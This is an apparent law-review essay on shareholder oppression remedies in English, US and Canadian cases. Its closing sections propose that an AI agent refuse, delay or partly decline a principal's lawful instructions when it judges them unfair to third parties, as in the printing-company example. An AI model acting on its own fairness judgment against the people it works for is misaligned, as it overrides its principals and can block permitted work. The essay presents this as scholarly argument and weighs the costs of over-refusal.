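The House of Lords took a more cautious view in *O'Neill v Phillips*. Phillips owned a company that stripped asbestos from buildings. In 1985 he gave 25 of its 100 shares to O'Neill, who had joined two years earlier as a manual worker. O'Neill was soon running the business and receiving half the profits. He left some of his earnings in the company, guaranteed its bank account and mortgaged his house to support it. By October 1990 Phillips had agreed in principle to raise O'Neill's stake to half once the company's net assets reached £500,000, but they never signed an agreement. The construction industry went into recession the next year. Phillips resumed running the business and told O'Neill that he would now get only his salary and any dividends on his 25%.

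The Court of Appeal decided that O'Neill had a "legitimate expectation" of the extra shares and half the profits, and ordered Phillips to buy him out. The House of Lords reversed this. Lord Hoffmann had borrowed the phrase from public law in an earlier company case, and now said that using it was probably a mistake. O'Neill had reasonably expected the shares in the sense that he seemed likely to get them. But Phillips had never promised them, and had offered equal profits only while O'Neill ran the company. Phillips therefore did not act unfairly by refusing him the shares or ending the equal split.

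Under this approach, a minority owner ordinarily cannot complain unless the controllers have broken the terms on which the owners agreed to run the company, or have used its rules in a way that equity would treat as bad faith. As a cross-check, Hoffmann suggested asking whether the use of power would conflict with promises that the owners appear to have exchanged, by words or conduct, even if those promises are not enforceable as a contract. He also accepted that unfairness can arise without a broken promise, for example when an event destroys the basis on which people went into business together and the majority insists on carrying on.

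Hoffmann's reason was partly practical. Such claims were often long and expensive, and he thought lawyers should be able to tell clients whether they were likely to win. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had worried that his definition might leave some deserving claimants without a remedy.

The judgment distinguishes what someone can predict from what they are entitled to. An employee who has received a generous bonus for five years can sensibly predict another, but the employer may have done nothing to give up the right to stop. The distinction is useful for any test based on expectations, because people can form accurate predictions about almost anything. The judgment may depart less from the American cases than it first appears to. A court following *Meiselman* might also have ruled against O'Neill, because Phillips never accepted an unconditional duty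 to share the profits or hand over the shares. The two approaches are more likely to give different results where years of conduct have created an understanding but nothing much like a promise.

Hoffmann was more generous to minority shareholders whom the majority excludes. In 1985 O'Neill was only an employee who had been given some shares. After he had invested his own earnings and put his house at risk, Phillips could not fairly have removed him from the business without giving him the chance to sell his shares at a fair price. A reasonable offer would normally value the shares as a proportion of the whole company, with no discount for a minority stake. An independent expert would set the price if the owners could not agree, and both sides would have equal access to the relevant information.

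The majority can fairly exclude a minority owner if it makes a reasonable offer to buy their shares. O'Neill could not claim unfair exclusion, because Phillips had kept him on as a director and manager. Hoffmann also refused to let minority owners demand a buyout merely because they had lost trust in the majority.

### Business purpose as a rival test

Courts in Massachusetts have focused on the duties of the people in control. In *Donahue v. Rodd Electrotype* (1975), the state's highest court held that owners of a close corporation owe one another substantially the same fiduciary duty as partners. The company had bought shares from a retiring member of the controlling family but would not buy a widow's shares on the same terms. The court held that she should have an equal opportunity to sell.

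Applied strictly, this duty would make it hard for a majority to run the company, so the court qualified it in *Wilkes v. Springside Nursing Home* (1976). Stanley Wilkes and three other investors had founded a nursing home, divided the work and drawn equal salaries as their return. Wilkes then persuaded the company to charge one of the others more for a property than he wanted to pay. The others later took Wilkes off the payroll, although he had done his job properly.

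Under the court's test, the controllers must first show a legitimate business purpose for what they did. If they can, the minority owner may still win by showing that the controllers could have achieved it in a less harmful way. The other three owners of the nursing home failed at the first step because they had simply wanted to stop Wilkes from receiving money.

The two siblings who replaced the third with a cheaper employee would do better on the first step, since saving $50,000 a year is a legitimate purpose. But on the second step, they could have made the same saving and still paid the third sibling a dividend. The second step resembles the duty in OpenAI's Model Spec to cause as little disruption as possible. The first goes beyond that duty because it lets a court reject the controllers' reason for acting.

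The Massachusetts test and the expectations standard both favour the minority in a typical squeeze-out, but they can differ when the controllers have a respectable reason. Moll (2000), in *Shareholder Oppression in Close Corporations*, compares two cases in which the majority dismissed a minority owner, citing poor work. In *Priebe v. O'Malley* (1993), an Ohio court accepted this as a legitimate business purpose and denied relief. In *Balvik v. Sylvester* (1987), the North Dakota Supreme Court thought it hardly mattered whether there was cause for the dismissal, because the majority had frozen Balvik out of a business in which he reasonably expected to take part.

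Moll argues that courts should start from the effect on the minority but leave the majority some discretion, because reasonable investors would not have agreed in advance to accept anything that made the company more profitable. This seems right for someone who invested their savings and left another job. It is less clear that a minority owner's own misconduct should count for as little as it did in *Balvik*. The Connecticut court in *Manere* gave such misconduct much more weight.

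Means and Moll think the Massachusetts approach has a deeper problem. It makes the majority fiduciaries but also recognises their right to what *Wilkes* calls "selfish ownership", and judges have little guidance on how to reconcile the two in each case. Looking for a shared understanding instead gives judges something to investigate outside their own sense of fairness. This advantage is smaller when the evidence is thin, because a judge who must infer an unspoken bargain will tend to infer a fair one. *Wilkes* can also protect people who never reached an understanding, since the controllers still have to justify themselves.

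### The case for leaving it to contract

Some courts reject any special protection for minority owners. The leading example is *Nixon v. Blackwell* (1993), in which the Delaware Supreme Court considered a company whose founder had left voting shares largely to employees and nonvoting shares largely to family. The company helped employees turn their shares into cash but offered the family shareholders no equivalent. The court found no unfairness, saying that people buying minority stakes can bargain for protection before they pay, and that imposing a buyout nobody had agreed to would "do violence to normal corporate practice".

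In *Ritchie v. Rupe* (2014), a widow wanted to sell an 18% stake in a Texas family company, and the other owners refused to meet potential buyers. The Texas Supreme Court ruled against her. It held that directors act oppressively under the state's statute only if they abuse their authority with intent to harm a shareholder, do not honestly exercise their business judgment, and thereby put the company at serious risk. It also declined to recognise a separate common-law claim for oppression. The court observed that difficulty in selling is an inherent feature of owning shares in a close corporation.

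Means and Moll set out economists' argument for this position before answering it. Economists argue that investors should pay less for shares with less protection. If a stake would be worth $100,000 with a guaranteed buyout but costs $70,000 without one, the $30,000 discount already compensates the buyer for the risk. If a court later orders a buyout, the buyer gets both the discount and the protection. Economists also argue that clear rules let people plan, and that investors who see others lose money learn to consult a lawyer first. An early critic of oppression statutes feared that a single stubborn shareholder could use them to extract money from the majority by threatening to sue.

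Means and Moll reply that real investors trust their relatives, cannot afford elaborate contracts and do not foresee the quarrel, so they are unlikely to have worked out a discount for it. Means and Moll also see some irony in the appeal to contract, since minority owners can contract for protection today largely because earlier judges bent company law when its strict rules produced unjust results.

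Means and Moll mainly criticize what they call contractual formalism, which they find even in states that accept the expectations standard. Some judges there decide a claim by asking whether contract law rules it out, for instance because the claimant had no written right to a job. Means and Moll object that this replaces the hard question of whether the expectation was reasonable with an easier one. If only contracts can create reasonable expectations, it makes no difference whether a state accepts the doctrine. They want judges to treat written agreements as evidence, alongside family ties and how the owners have behaved.

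The blog New York Business Divorce treats *Darwish Auto Group v. TD Bank* (2024), a New York decision, as part of the trend that Means and Moll criticise. Walid Darwish borrowed $62 million to buy ten car dealerships. In return, he signed agreements that gave control to a three-seat board, with two seats held by people linked to the lenders. When the board pushed him out, he argued that he had reasonably expected to run the business. The judge held that he could not reasonably expect more than the written agreements gave him. The blog accepts the result, and Means and Moll's approach need not change it, because Darwish had traded away the control he wanted back. The trend would matter more if judges treated a missing clause in a family firm the same way as an explicit clause in a $62 million loan.

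Means and Moll are more persuasive about people who invest on trust, although their approach makes disputes harder to predict, as Hoffmann worried. The argument from price is even weaker for people who never paid one. In both *Nixon* and *Ritchie*, the disputed shares had come largely through a founder's or a husband's estate. A defender of those decisions could answer that the original owner had the chance to bargain on the family's behalf. That answer does not work for the diner who cannot get a table, because nobody negotiated with the reseller on the diner's behalf. But a court would also find no understanding between the diner and the reseller.

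## The Canadian two-step test and its reach beyond owners

In Canada, people who have never owned part of a company can sometimes bring an oppression claim against it. Canadian law is therefore the closest precedent for protecting third parties from an AI agent's principal, since most of them own no part of the principal's business either. The Supreme Court of Canada has also turned the reasonable expectations standard into a two-step test with a list of factors, which clarifies what an agent would have to judge.

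### Who can complain

The *Canada Business Corporations Act* (1985) governs federally incorporated companies, and the provinces have similar laws. The federal act lets present and former holders of a company's securities (its shares and tradable debt) complain, as well as its present and former directors and officers. A federal official can also complain, as can "any other person who, in the discretion of a court, is a proper person". British Columbia's *Business Corporations Act* (2002) frames the remedy as one for shareholders, but it also lets a court hear any other "appropriate person".

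Under the *Canada Business Corporations Act*, a complainant must show that the company or its directors acted in a way that is "oppressive or unfairly prejudicial to or that unfairly disregards the interests of" a security holder, creditor, director or officer. Judges have discretion over who can bring a claim, but the statute fixes whose interests a claim can protect. A judge who finds a wrong can make almost any order to put it right, such as cancelling a transaction, awarding compensation or closing the company.

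Ordinary creditors, such as an unpaid supplier, have no automatic right to complain and must persuade the court that they are proper persons. Girgis (2022) explains in *The Oppression Remedy Tests* that courts turn away creditors who simply want to collect a debt, because creditors should protect themselves in their contracts. Courts are more willing to hear a creditor who has a direct financial interest in how the company is run and no legal right to stop those in control from abusing their power. Judges have compared such a creditor to a minority shareholder.

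### The BCE buyout

The Supreme Court of Canada's *BCE Inc. v. 1976 Debentureholders* (2008) arose after a group led by the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan proposed to buy BCE, the parent of the telephone company Bell Canada, for about $52 billion. It was a leveraged buyout, meaning the buyers would pay largely with borrowed money and the company would carry the debt. Shareholders would get $42.75 a share, about 40% above the market price. The buyers would put in nearly $8 billion of new equity, and Bell Canada would guarantee about $30 billion of BCE's debt.

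Bell Canada already owed $7.2 billion on debentures, which are long-term loans that investors can trade. The new debt would make it a riskier borrower. After BCE announced the deal, the debentures lost their investment-grade credit rating and about 20% of their market value on average. Holders whose rules barred them from keeping low-rated debt might have to sell at a loss. Bell Canada still owed all the debenture holders the interest and repayments it had promised.

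BCE's board at first told potential buyers that it was not interested. After months of speculation about a bid, it decided in 2007 to run an auction so that no single group of buyers could shut out the others. Three groups made offers, all of which would have added a lot of debt to Bell Canada. Several debentureholders wrote to the board asking it to consider their interests, and BCE replied that it would honour the terms of the debentures. The winning group's first offer included a merger involving Bell Canada that would have given the debentureholders a vote. The board told the group that this made its offer less competitive, so the group dropped the merger and raised its offer by 50 cents a share. Shareholders approved the deal by a majority of almost 98%.

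The debentureholders claimed oppression and opposed the court approval that the plan needed. A Quebec trial judge ruled against them on both points. The Quebec Court of Appeal refused approval because the directors had not looked for a way to restructure the deal that would spare the debentures. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2008 and gave its reasons in December. It held that the approval process mainly protects people whose legal rights a plan would change, and this plan did not change the debentureholders' legal rights.

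For oppression claims, the Court told judges to ask first whether the evidence supports the reasonable expectation that the claimant asserts and, if so, whether the company violated it by conduct that amounts to oppression, unfair prejudice or unfair disregard. The claimant must prove both and show that the conduct caused an injury the court can compensate.

Oppression in this narrower sense is harsh or abusive conduct that suggests bad faith. Unfair prejudice involves a less blameworthy state of mind but still has unfair consequences. The Court's examples include squeezing out a minority owner and failing to disclose deals with related parties. Unfair disregard means treating an interest as unimportant, for instance by failing to deliver the claimant's property. The categories overlap, and the Court expected the two questions to merge in most cases.

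Another of the Court's examples of unfair prejudice is changing a company's structure to drastically alter its debt ratios, which sounds a lot like the BCE buyout. But the Court didn't have to decide whether the buyout was unfair in this way, because the debentureholders failed to show that the directors had defeated any reasonable expectation.

### What makes an expectation reasonable

The Supreme Court of Canada said that anyone with a stake in a company can expect fair treatment, but that most claims depend on a more specific expectation. It drew seven factors from earlier cases for deciding whether such an expectation is reasonable.

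One factor is general commercial practice. A company that departs from normal practice in a way that undermines someone's legal rights will usually have to provide a remedy. This counted against the debentureholders because leveraged buyouts were common, even if few were as large as this one.

Judges also consider the nature of the company and the relationship between the parties. Directors of a small private company have more freedom to skip formalities than directors of a large public one. Relatives or friends who own a company together may be entitled to expect things of one another that strangers investing in a listed company cannot. The debentureholders were large institutions lending to a subsidiary of a public company.

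Past practice can also create an expectation. In *Gibbons v. Medical Carriers* (2001), a Manitoba court found that shareholders could expect the company to distribute money only in proportion to their shares. New directors defeated this expectation by paying themselves fees. But a company may change its practice for a valid commercial reason if the change doesn't undermine the claimant's rights. Bell Canada had always kept its investment-grade rating, but the Court thought the bidding war had changed what lenders could reasonably expect.

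A court may ask what the claimant could have done to avoid the harm. Lenders can negotiate terms that protect them if a company changes hands or its credit rating falls. Bell Canada's debentures had no such terms, although the holders included some of Canada's largest financial institutions and pension funds.

Representations and agreements also matter, including a company's public statements. Bell Canada's statements suggested that it was committed to an investment-grade rating, but the prospectuses describing the debentures warned investors not to rely on those statements.

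The remaining factor, the fair resolution of conflicting interests, is the hardest to apply because it brings in what everyone else could expect. Directors owe their duty to the company itself, and the Court said this includes fair treatment of the people affected by the company's decisions. No group automatically comes first. Directors need not have chosen the option a claimant prefers unless it was definitely available and clearly better for the company.

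The Court did not rank the factors or explain how to weigh them. It did not need to in *BCE*, because it thought all seven counted against the debentureholders.

### The right to be considered

The debentureholders mainly argued that they could expect the directors to preserve the debentures' investment-grade rating. The Court rejected this because the debentureholders had been warned and had failed to negotiate protections. They also argued, more modestly, that they could expect the directors to consider their interests. The Court accepted this, even though no contract required the directors to do so, because the buyout could affect the debentureholders so much.

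But the Court found that the directors had met this expectation. One director had met representatives of the debentureholders, and the board had told bidders that it would consider how their plans affected the debentures, especially whether they respected the holders' contractual rights. The board then decided to honour those rights and promise nothing more. The Court thought the debentureholders were asking for more than consideration, since they wanted the directors to find a deal that paid shareholders well and kept up the price of the debentures. All three bids relied on heavy borrowing, and there was no evidence that such a deal was possible.

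The board gave the debentureholders' interests fairly little consideration. It didn't get an independent opinion on whether the deal was fair to them, and it had encouraged the winning group to drop the merger that would have given them a vote. If this is enough, directors can satisfy the duty without giving up anything. The duty has more force when controllers ignore an interest completely. It might also have more force when they could easily have avoided the harm, since the Court relied on the lack of evidence that BCE could have done so.

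### Deference to directors

Under Canada's version of the business judgment rule, courts accept a board's decision if it falls within a range of reasonable alternatives. The Court applied this rule to decisions about balancing the interests of different groups, reasoning that directors are often better placed than judges to know what is best for the company. BCE's directors had created a committee with no members from management to supervise the auction, and had taken legal and financial advice. The trial judge had accepted evidence that Bell Canada needed significant changes to remain successful. The Court therefore saw no reason to ask whether the directors had made the perfect choice.

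Sarah Bradley, a Canadian law professor, thinks the judgment made directors' duties less clear. In *BCE Inc. v. 1976 Debentureholders*, a commentary named after the case, she objects that the Court added "virtually unexplained" duties to treat people fairly and to run the company as a good corporate citizen. She compares this with the American rule that once a sale is inevitable, directors must get the best value they can for shareholders. She thinks people in business may need clear, predictable rules even more than fair ones.

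The American rule would probably have led to the same result in *BCE* with less to argue about. It is simpler because it settles in advance whose interests come first. Under the Canadian test, directors have to work this out in each case, which is a serious drawback if the decision-maker is an AI agent that has to act within seconds.

### Landlords and dismissed employees

An early case about creditors, *First Edmonton Place v. 315888 Alberta* (1988), involved a landlord who used cash and a long rent-free period to persuade a company owned by three lawyers to lease offices. The lawyers' firm used the offices and moved out soon after the rent became payable, leaving the landlord with a tenant that could not pay. The Alberta judge thought a creditor could be a proper person if the controllers had used the company to commit a fraud, or had defeated an expectation arising from the way the relationship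 began. The judge also considered whether the creditor could have foreseen the problem and guarded against it. A higher court varied the decision the next year, but the Supreme Court cited it in *BCE* when discussing the steps claimants could have taken to protect themselves.

In *JSM Corp v Brick*, another landlord sued a group of companies over an unexpired lease. The trial judge found oppression and ordered one of the companies to pay damages equal to the remaining rent. The Ontario Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that when businesses negotiate at arm's length, their reasonable expectations are the ones they put into their agreement. But as Girgis notes, the court also recognised that creditors cannot protect themselves from "internal and unlawful corporate maneuvers".

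A dismissed employee may be in a worse position than a landlord, because few people negotiate a job with the employer's insolvency in mind. In the Ontario Court of Appeal's *Downtown Eatery (1993) Ltd. v. Ontario et al* (2001), Joseph Alouche had worked at a nightclub run by several companies controlled by the same two people. According to Emond Harnden's *A simple and common scenario*, one company owned the premises, another held the liquor licence, a third owned the equipment and a fourth paid the staff.

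Alouche won a wrongful dismissal suit against the company that paid him. A few months before the trial, its directors had closed it down and moved its assets to other companies in the group, so it could not pay him. The trial judge refused an oppression remedy because the reorganisation had a valid business purpose and the directors had not carried it out to defeat his claim. The Court of Appeal held that Alouche did not have to prove that the directors intended to harm him. He could reasonably expect them to keep a reserve in case he won, and their failure to do so unfairly prejudiced or disregarded his interests. As under the second step of the *Wilkes* test, a valid business purpose did not excuse a harm that the controllers could have avoided.

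Girgis discusses a more recent example, *Wisser v. CEM* (2022). An Alberta consulting firm gave Wisser four weeks' severance pay when it dismissed him after seven and a half years. While his claim for more was pending, the firm's two directors transferred its assets to themselves and started a new company that did essentially the same work. The judge found unfair prejudice and unfair disregard, but not oppression in the narrow sense, because she did not think the directors had acted in bad faith. Girgis finds this hard to follow, since the judge had also found that the new company achieved nothing except to shed the liability to Wisser. The label should make little difference to the compensation, because the remedy is meant to correct the harm, not to punish. The test is therefore easier to use when nobody can establish what the controllers intended.

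### Kaplan v. Spocket

The Supreme Court of British Columbia's *Kaplan v. Spocket Inc* (2026) shows how judges now apply the test. Spocket, a technology company, gave its staff options to buy shares cheaply. Kimberly Kaplan, a consultant who had worked for months in return for options alone, bought 36,009 shares in 2020 for five US cents each. Kaylee Astle, the former head of operations and finance, bought 114,383 at the same price. Both bought after they had stopped working there, as the plan allowed. They also signed powers of attorney that let Spocket's chief executive, Saba Mohebpour, agree on their behalf to changes in the shareholders' agreements.

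In January 2023, Spocket changed its main shareholders' agreement so that it could buy back shares from people who had left or whom it considered competitors. Mohebpour consented for himself, as the owner of about 80% of the common shares, and for Kaplan and Astle, who did not know about the change. In March the company took back Kaplan's shares at 18 cents each, their value when her consultancy ended, before she had bought any. It declared Astle a competitor and paid her the original five cents a share. An independent appraiser had valued the shares at 80 cents each the previous April.

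The directors argued the agreements authorised everything they had done. The judge accepted that they had the power to amend the agreement, but held that the two women could still reasonably expect to remain shareholders. Spocket had previously let former staff keep their shares, and it showed no valid commercial reason for the change. The directors said the new terms were standard in the industry, but admitted they knew this only from their lawyer. Kaplan and Astle could have taken legal advice before signing, but that would not have helped them stop an amendment they didn't know about.

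Some of the evidence favoured the company. The option plan was meant to reward people for continuing to work there, and neither woman still worked there when she bought her shares. The judge was also troubled that their sworn statements described their expectations in nearly identical words, apparently written to fit the legal test. The judge still inferred the expectations from the circumstances. That was probably right on the facts, but the similar statements show how easily claimants can tailor an expectation to a published test.

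Spocket also relied on the business judgment rule. It argued that because directors must act in the company's best interests and these directors had approved the changes, the changes must have been in its best interests. The judge pointed out that this was circular. Courts defer to a board's reasons, so a board needs to be able to show that it had reasons. Spocket's board had kept no minutes and could offer little evidence of how the changes helped the company, whereas BCE's directors could point to an auction, competing bids and outside advice.

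The judge found unfair prejudice but no oppression in the narrow sense. Buying back former employees' shares might have been fair in itself, but it was unfair to do it without notice and at a price set many months earlier. It was also unfair to declare Astle a competitor without giving her a chance to respond. The judge ordered Spocket to pay the difference between 80 cents a share and what it had already paid, or US$22,325.58 to Kaplan and US$85,787.25 to Astle. She did not hold the directors personally liable under *Wilson v. Alharayeri* (2017), because there was no evidence that they had acted in bad faith or benefited personally.

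### People with no stake in the company

Kaplan and Astle were shareholders, and the courts protected Alouche and Wisser because companies owed them money. Courts have sometimes extended the right to bring a claim beyond shareholders and creditors. Mondaq's *Ontario Court of Appeal Summaries December 18 December 22 2017* (2017) reports that Ontario's highest court has set out when a court-appointed monitor overseeing an insolvent company's restructuring can be a complainant. But the claim must still concern harm to a security holder, creditor, director or officer. Judges can also refuse people who have little connection with the events. Mondaq's *Corporation Formed to Claim Oppression Not a Complainant Under Section 250(e)* reports that an Ontario court, applying a similar statute for non-profit corporations, turned away an organisation apparently set up to bring the lawsuit.

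In *BCE*, the Supreme Court said that directors may consider the interests of employees, consumers, governments and the environment. This does not give any of them a right to sue for oppression. Canadian courts do not appear to have granted standing to anyone whose only connection with a company was that its decisions hurt them, such as a neighbour, a competitor or a customer to whom it owed nothing.

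A tenant might qualify in a limited way. If a landlord's company owes the tenant a deposit and the directors empty the company to avoid repaying it, the tenant is a creditor in much the same position as Alouche. A complaint about high rent or slow repairs would probably fail because it has little to do with the tenant's interests as a creditor. The diner who cannot get a table has no claim because the reseller owes the diner nothing.

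## The standard restated as a test for an AI agent

The diner would have no claim in a Canadian court, but a developer could still train an AI agent to consider the questions that a Canadian judge considers. The main difference is that the agent would have to decide before it acted, usually after hearing only from its principal, whereas a judge hears about a squeeze-out months or years later, with lawyers on both sides.

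### Company law in the study of AI alignment

Scholars have already used company law to think about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human goals and values. The most direct attempt is Weitzel's *AI Governance as Corporate Governance*, a draft of the article *Governing Systems Through Corporate Theory* (2024). Weitzel argues that corporate theorists have spent a century on the same problem under other names. They would describe an AI system's failure to serve its user in terms of agency costs, the losses that owners suffer because managers have aims of their own. If the system served its user at society's expense, they would see a problem of corporate purpose, the debate over whose benefit a company should pursue. Weitzel borrows a governance structure with several tiers from company law and reports that it gave better control and performance than a single AI agent.

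A squeeze-out fits neither heading well, because the managers are doing what the controlling owner wants and the loss falls on one identifiable person rather than on society at large.

Other scholars have also connected the two fields. Tallarita (2023), in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, called alignment "quite similar" to the central problem of corporate governance, in a passage that Kolt quotes. Gadinis (2026), in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, examines how company law already governs AI developers, as in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Rhee (2026), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, concludes that an AI system could manage a firm only if it could fulfill a manager's legal duties.

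Much of the work on legal duties for AI agents concerns fiduciary duties to users. Nay's *Law Informs Code* (2022) presents fiduciary law as a way to align powerful agents with the people they serve. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) comes closer to the language of the oppression cases by describing legal standards as methods for interpreting incomplete statements of what humans expect, but those humans are the people who deploy the system.

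*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) records the nearest idea to an oppression standard, which is that AI systems might owe fiduciary duties to a broad set of stakeholders, perhaps even the general public, and balance those duties against one another. Human fiduciaries sometimes do this. Kolt gives the example of a trustee, who may have to deal impartially with several beneficiaries. But a trustee holds the property for all of them, whereas an agent that was impartial between the reseller and the diner could hardly still be the reseller's agent. The oppression standard suits this situation better because it leaves the agent with one principal and limits what that principal can have it do.

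Nobody appears to have proposed the oppression standard as a rule for AI agents. The four-step expectations test below is therefore a reconstruction from the company cases, and no court or developer has adopted it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* gives a reason to attempt such borrowings, since even failed ones may expose the shortcomings of current approaches.

### The four steps

Before carrying out an instruction, the agent would go through these steps:

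1. Identify the people whom the instruction affects, and work out what each of them can reasonably expect from the principal.
2. Judge whether carrying out the instruction would unfairly defeat any of those expectations.
3. If so, consider whether the principal has a legitimate purpose, and whether a less harmful act would serve it.
4. Choose the response that prevents the unfair harm with the least interference in what the principal wants.

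As in the company cases, an expectation counts only if the principal knew or should have known of it and at least tacitly accepted it. The agent can use the Supreme Court of Canada's seven factors, such as past practice, to look for evidence.

Contracts are only part of this evidence. Mondaq's *Oppression remedy business realities not just narrow legalities* describes a Canadian case in which Pereira's company fired him, removed him as a director and made him sell his unvested shares. The first judge found that he could not reasonably expect to keep his position indefinitely. The Ontario Court of Appeal sent the case to trial because the judge had relied too heavily on the documents and overlooked other circumstances, including Pereira's part in founding the business. An AI agent could easily make the same mistake because it may have only the documents.

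The agent must also understand the relationship between the principal and the person affected. *When artificial intelligence and the law collide*, by Cole and Cooper, describes the case of Lanmar, an Australian defence consulting firm whose three equal owners were all directors. In early 2025 two of them became unhappy with the work of the third, Drew Landes, and asked ChatGPT what to do. It produced a plan called "HR problem resolution", which treated Landes as an underperforming employee and ended by removing him from daily management. The two followed it for months. In July 2026 the New South Wales Supreme Court held that they had oppressed Landes's company, which owned his shares. TheLawyerMag's *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm* quotes the judge as saying that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser". ChatGPT only gave advice, and the two men may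 have described Landes in a way that led to the error. But an agent that mistook a co-owner for an employee would get the remaining steps wrong too, because a co-owner can expect much more.

The second step, like the Canadian cases, does not require the principal to be acting illegally or in bad faith. The harm must be substantial and must go beyond losing a vote or a bargain. Typical signs of unfairness are that the principal is taking back something the person has already paid or worked for, acting without notice, or setting the price for both sides.

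The third step comes from the *Wilkes* case in Massachusetts. American courts usually treat its approach and the expectations test as rivals, but combining them makes sense for an AI agent because an agent that has not yet acted can still choose a less harmful course. By the time a court hears a case, the harm is done, and proof that the controllers had a less harmful option serves mainly to justify compensation. The principal does not have to justify every instruction, because the agent considers an instruction's purpose only after finding that it is likely to be unfair.

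### The range of responses

The agent has five possible responses, which interfere more and more with the principal's wishes.

| Response | When it fits | Closest thing a court can do |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | The instruction does not unfairly defeat anyone's reasonable expectation, or it serves a legitimate purpose that no milder act would serve | Dismiss the claim |
| Comply by milder means | The purpose is legitimate, and the principal has left the method open | Let the decision stand but change its terms |
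| Ask the principal | The agent lacks a fact that could change its answer, or the milder act needs approval | Hear evidence from both sides |
| Decline part | The agent can separate the unfair part from the rest | Cancel one transaction and leave the others alone |
| Refuse | The harm is the purpose, or every part of the instruction contributes to it | Forbid the conduct |

Canadian courts follow a similar principle of restraint. In *Wilson v. Alharayeri*, the Supreme Court of Canada said that an order should go no further than necessary to correct the oppression, according to Canadian Lawyer's *SCC confirms principles of oppression remedy in personal liability*. AI developers have a commercial reason to want the same restraint. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that too many refusals make a system less useful without making anyone safer, though too few let it do foreseeable damage.

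Choosing a milder method comes before asking because it doesn't interrupt the principal. Asking is more useful when the principal may not have intended the harm. CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025) describes AI systems that follow an objective literally but miss what the principal meant. A landlord who tells an agent to cut costs may be glad to hear that the cheapest option would leave tenants without heating for a week. But the agent can't ask about everything. Boeglin notes that the user won't always be available, and an assistant that constantly needs approval won't be very useful in the long run.

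When the agent declines part of an instruction, it should tell the principal which part. If it pretended to comply but did the job badly, it would be deceiving the principal, who might then rely on the faulty work.

A court can order a buyout at fair value or award damages, which lets the controllers keep what they wanted as long as they pay for it. An AI agent can't make its principal pay anyone. It can draft a fair offer, and it can decline to send an unfair one. Refusal therefore sometimes blocks a transaction that a court would have allowed on fairer terms. The judge in *Kaplan v. Spocket* let the company keep the shares and pay more for them, but an agent that refused to process the buyback would have stopped the transaction. Refusal is also weaker than a court order, because the principal can do the job by hand or find a more obedient agent.

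An agent would also apply the standard to every instruction it received, whereas judges apply it to a small number of serious disputes, because few minority owners ever sue. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss a similar worry about agents that follow the law: people dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, and automation can enforce rules more strictly than legislators ever expected. The requirement of substantial harm therefore matters even more for an agent than for a court. Without it, an owner might have to justify telling an agent to move a colleague to a smaller office.

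### Warning the third party

The agent could also warn the person it would otherwise harm. Kaplan and Astle might have objected to the new terms in time if somebody had told them. A warning can help even if the principal finds another way to carry out the plan after the agent refuses.

However, warning the third party turns the agent against its principal in a way that refusing does not. Agency law forbids an agent to use the principal's confidences for other purposes, and few people would tell an assistant anything sensitive if it might write to the other side. The agent has usually heard only one version of events, and it can't take back a message once someone has read it. OpenAI's Model Spec also bars models from acting as enforcers.

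The law sometimes requires professionals to protect outsiders from a client. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. That case involved a threat to kill, which is far more serious than a low offer for shares.

Warning a third party without the principal's consent should therefore stay off the list, at least for lawful financial harm. The agent can still suggest that the principal give notice, which is often the milder act the third step calls for. If the minority owner asks the agent about a plan, the agent can decline to answer but shouldn't deny that the plan exists. The agent can also keep records. Kolt observes that developers can design AI agents to log their activities in detail, which is hard to do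 with human agents. If the dispute reached a court, those logs could show what the principal ordered and why.

### The 70 percent owner and the 30 percent owner

Suppose two people own a printing company. The majority owner holds 70% and has an AI agent that handles payroll, payments and letters. The minority owner invested $150,000 twelve years ago, left another job to work there and holds the other 30%.

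The company pays the minority owner a salary of $90,000. After salaries, it makes a profit of $300,000 a year, and for the past ten years it has paid out $200,000 of this annually as dividends, of which the minority owner gets $60,000. An independent accountant has just valued the company at $2 million, so a 30% share is worth $600,000 without a minority discount. The majority owner now tells the agent to end the minority owner's salary, stop all dividends and offer $200,000 for the shares.

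The minority owner can reasonably expect a proportional share of the company's gains, and ten years of dividends make this harder for the majority owner to deny. The expectation of a job is more debatable. The agent might find no written promise of one, but the minority owner invested in the company and left another job, which suggests that both owners regarded the work as part of the bargain.

Carrying out all three instructions would end the minority owner's $150,000 income from the company. The minority owner could earn a salary elsewhere but could not replace the dividends without selling the shares, and the only likely buyer is offering a third of their value. Losing the income would pressure the minority owner to accept. This is a typical squeeze-out, and the agent should conclude that it is probably unfair. If the company were in New York, the minority owner could petition a court,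 since the threshold is 20% of the votes, according to New York Business Divorce.

The agent should then ask the majority owner what the instructions are for. Suppose the majority owner answers that the company needs $120,000 more than it has saved to buy a new press, and that new software does most of the minority owner's job. Both purposes are legitimate. But the company could buy the press and still pay $80,000 in dividends this year, including $24,000 to the minority owner. If the job is no longer needed, the majority owner can end it fairly by offering a fair price for the minority owner's shares at the same time. Neither purpose explains an offer of $200,000.

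The agent should prepare the smaller dividend, refuse to send the $200,000 offer, and delay the dismissal until the majority owner agrees to make a fair offer. It could offer to draft a letter proposing $600,000. If the majority owner replies that the only aim is to make the other owner sell cheaply, the agent should refuse all three instructions, because each now serves that aim.

*Lanmar* supports this answer. The court accepted that the two directors probably believed Landes was underperforming. It still found it oppressive to exclude him from management without giving his company a chance to withdraw its capital on reasonable terms. The directors said a large tender justified paying lower dividends, but the court found they had stopped the payments to cut off income.

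The directors eventually made offers for the shares. Cole and Cooper explain that Landes would have had to resign and his company hand over its shares immediately, while the payments would have arrived in instalments and remained at risk for at least 18 months. The printing company's agent should therefore check the terms of an offer as well as the price. A promise of $600,000 over several years, from a business in which the minority owner no longer has a say, is worth less than $600,000.

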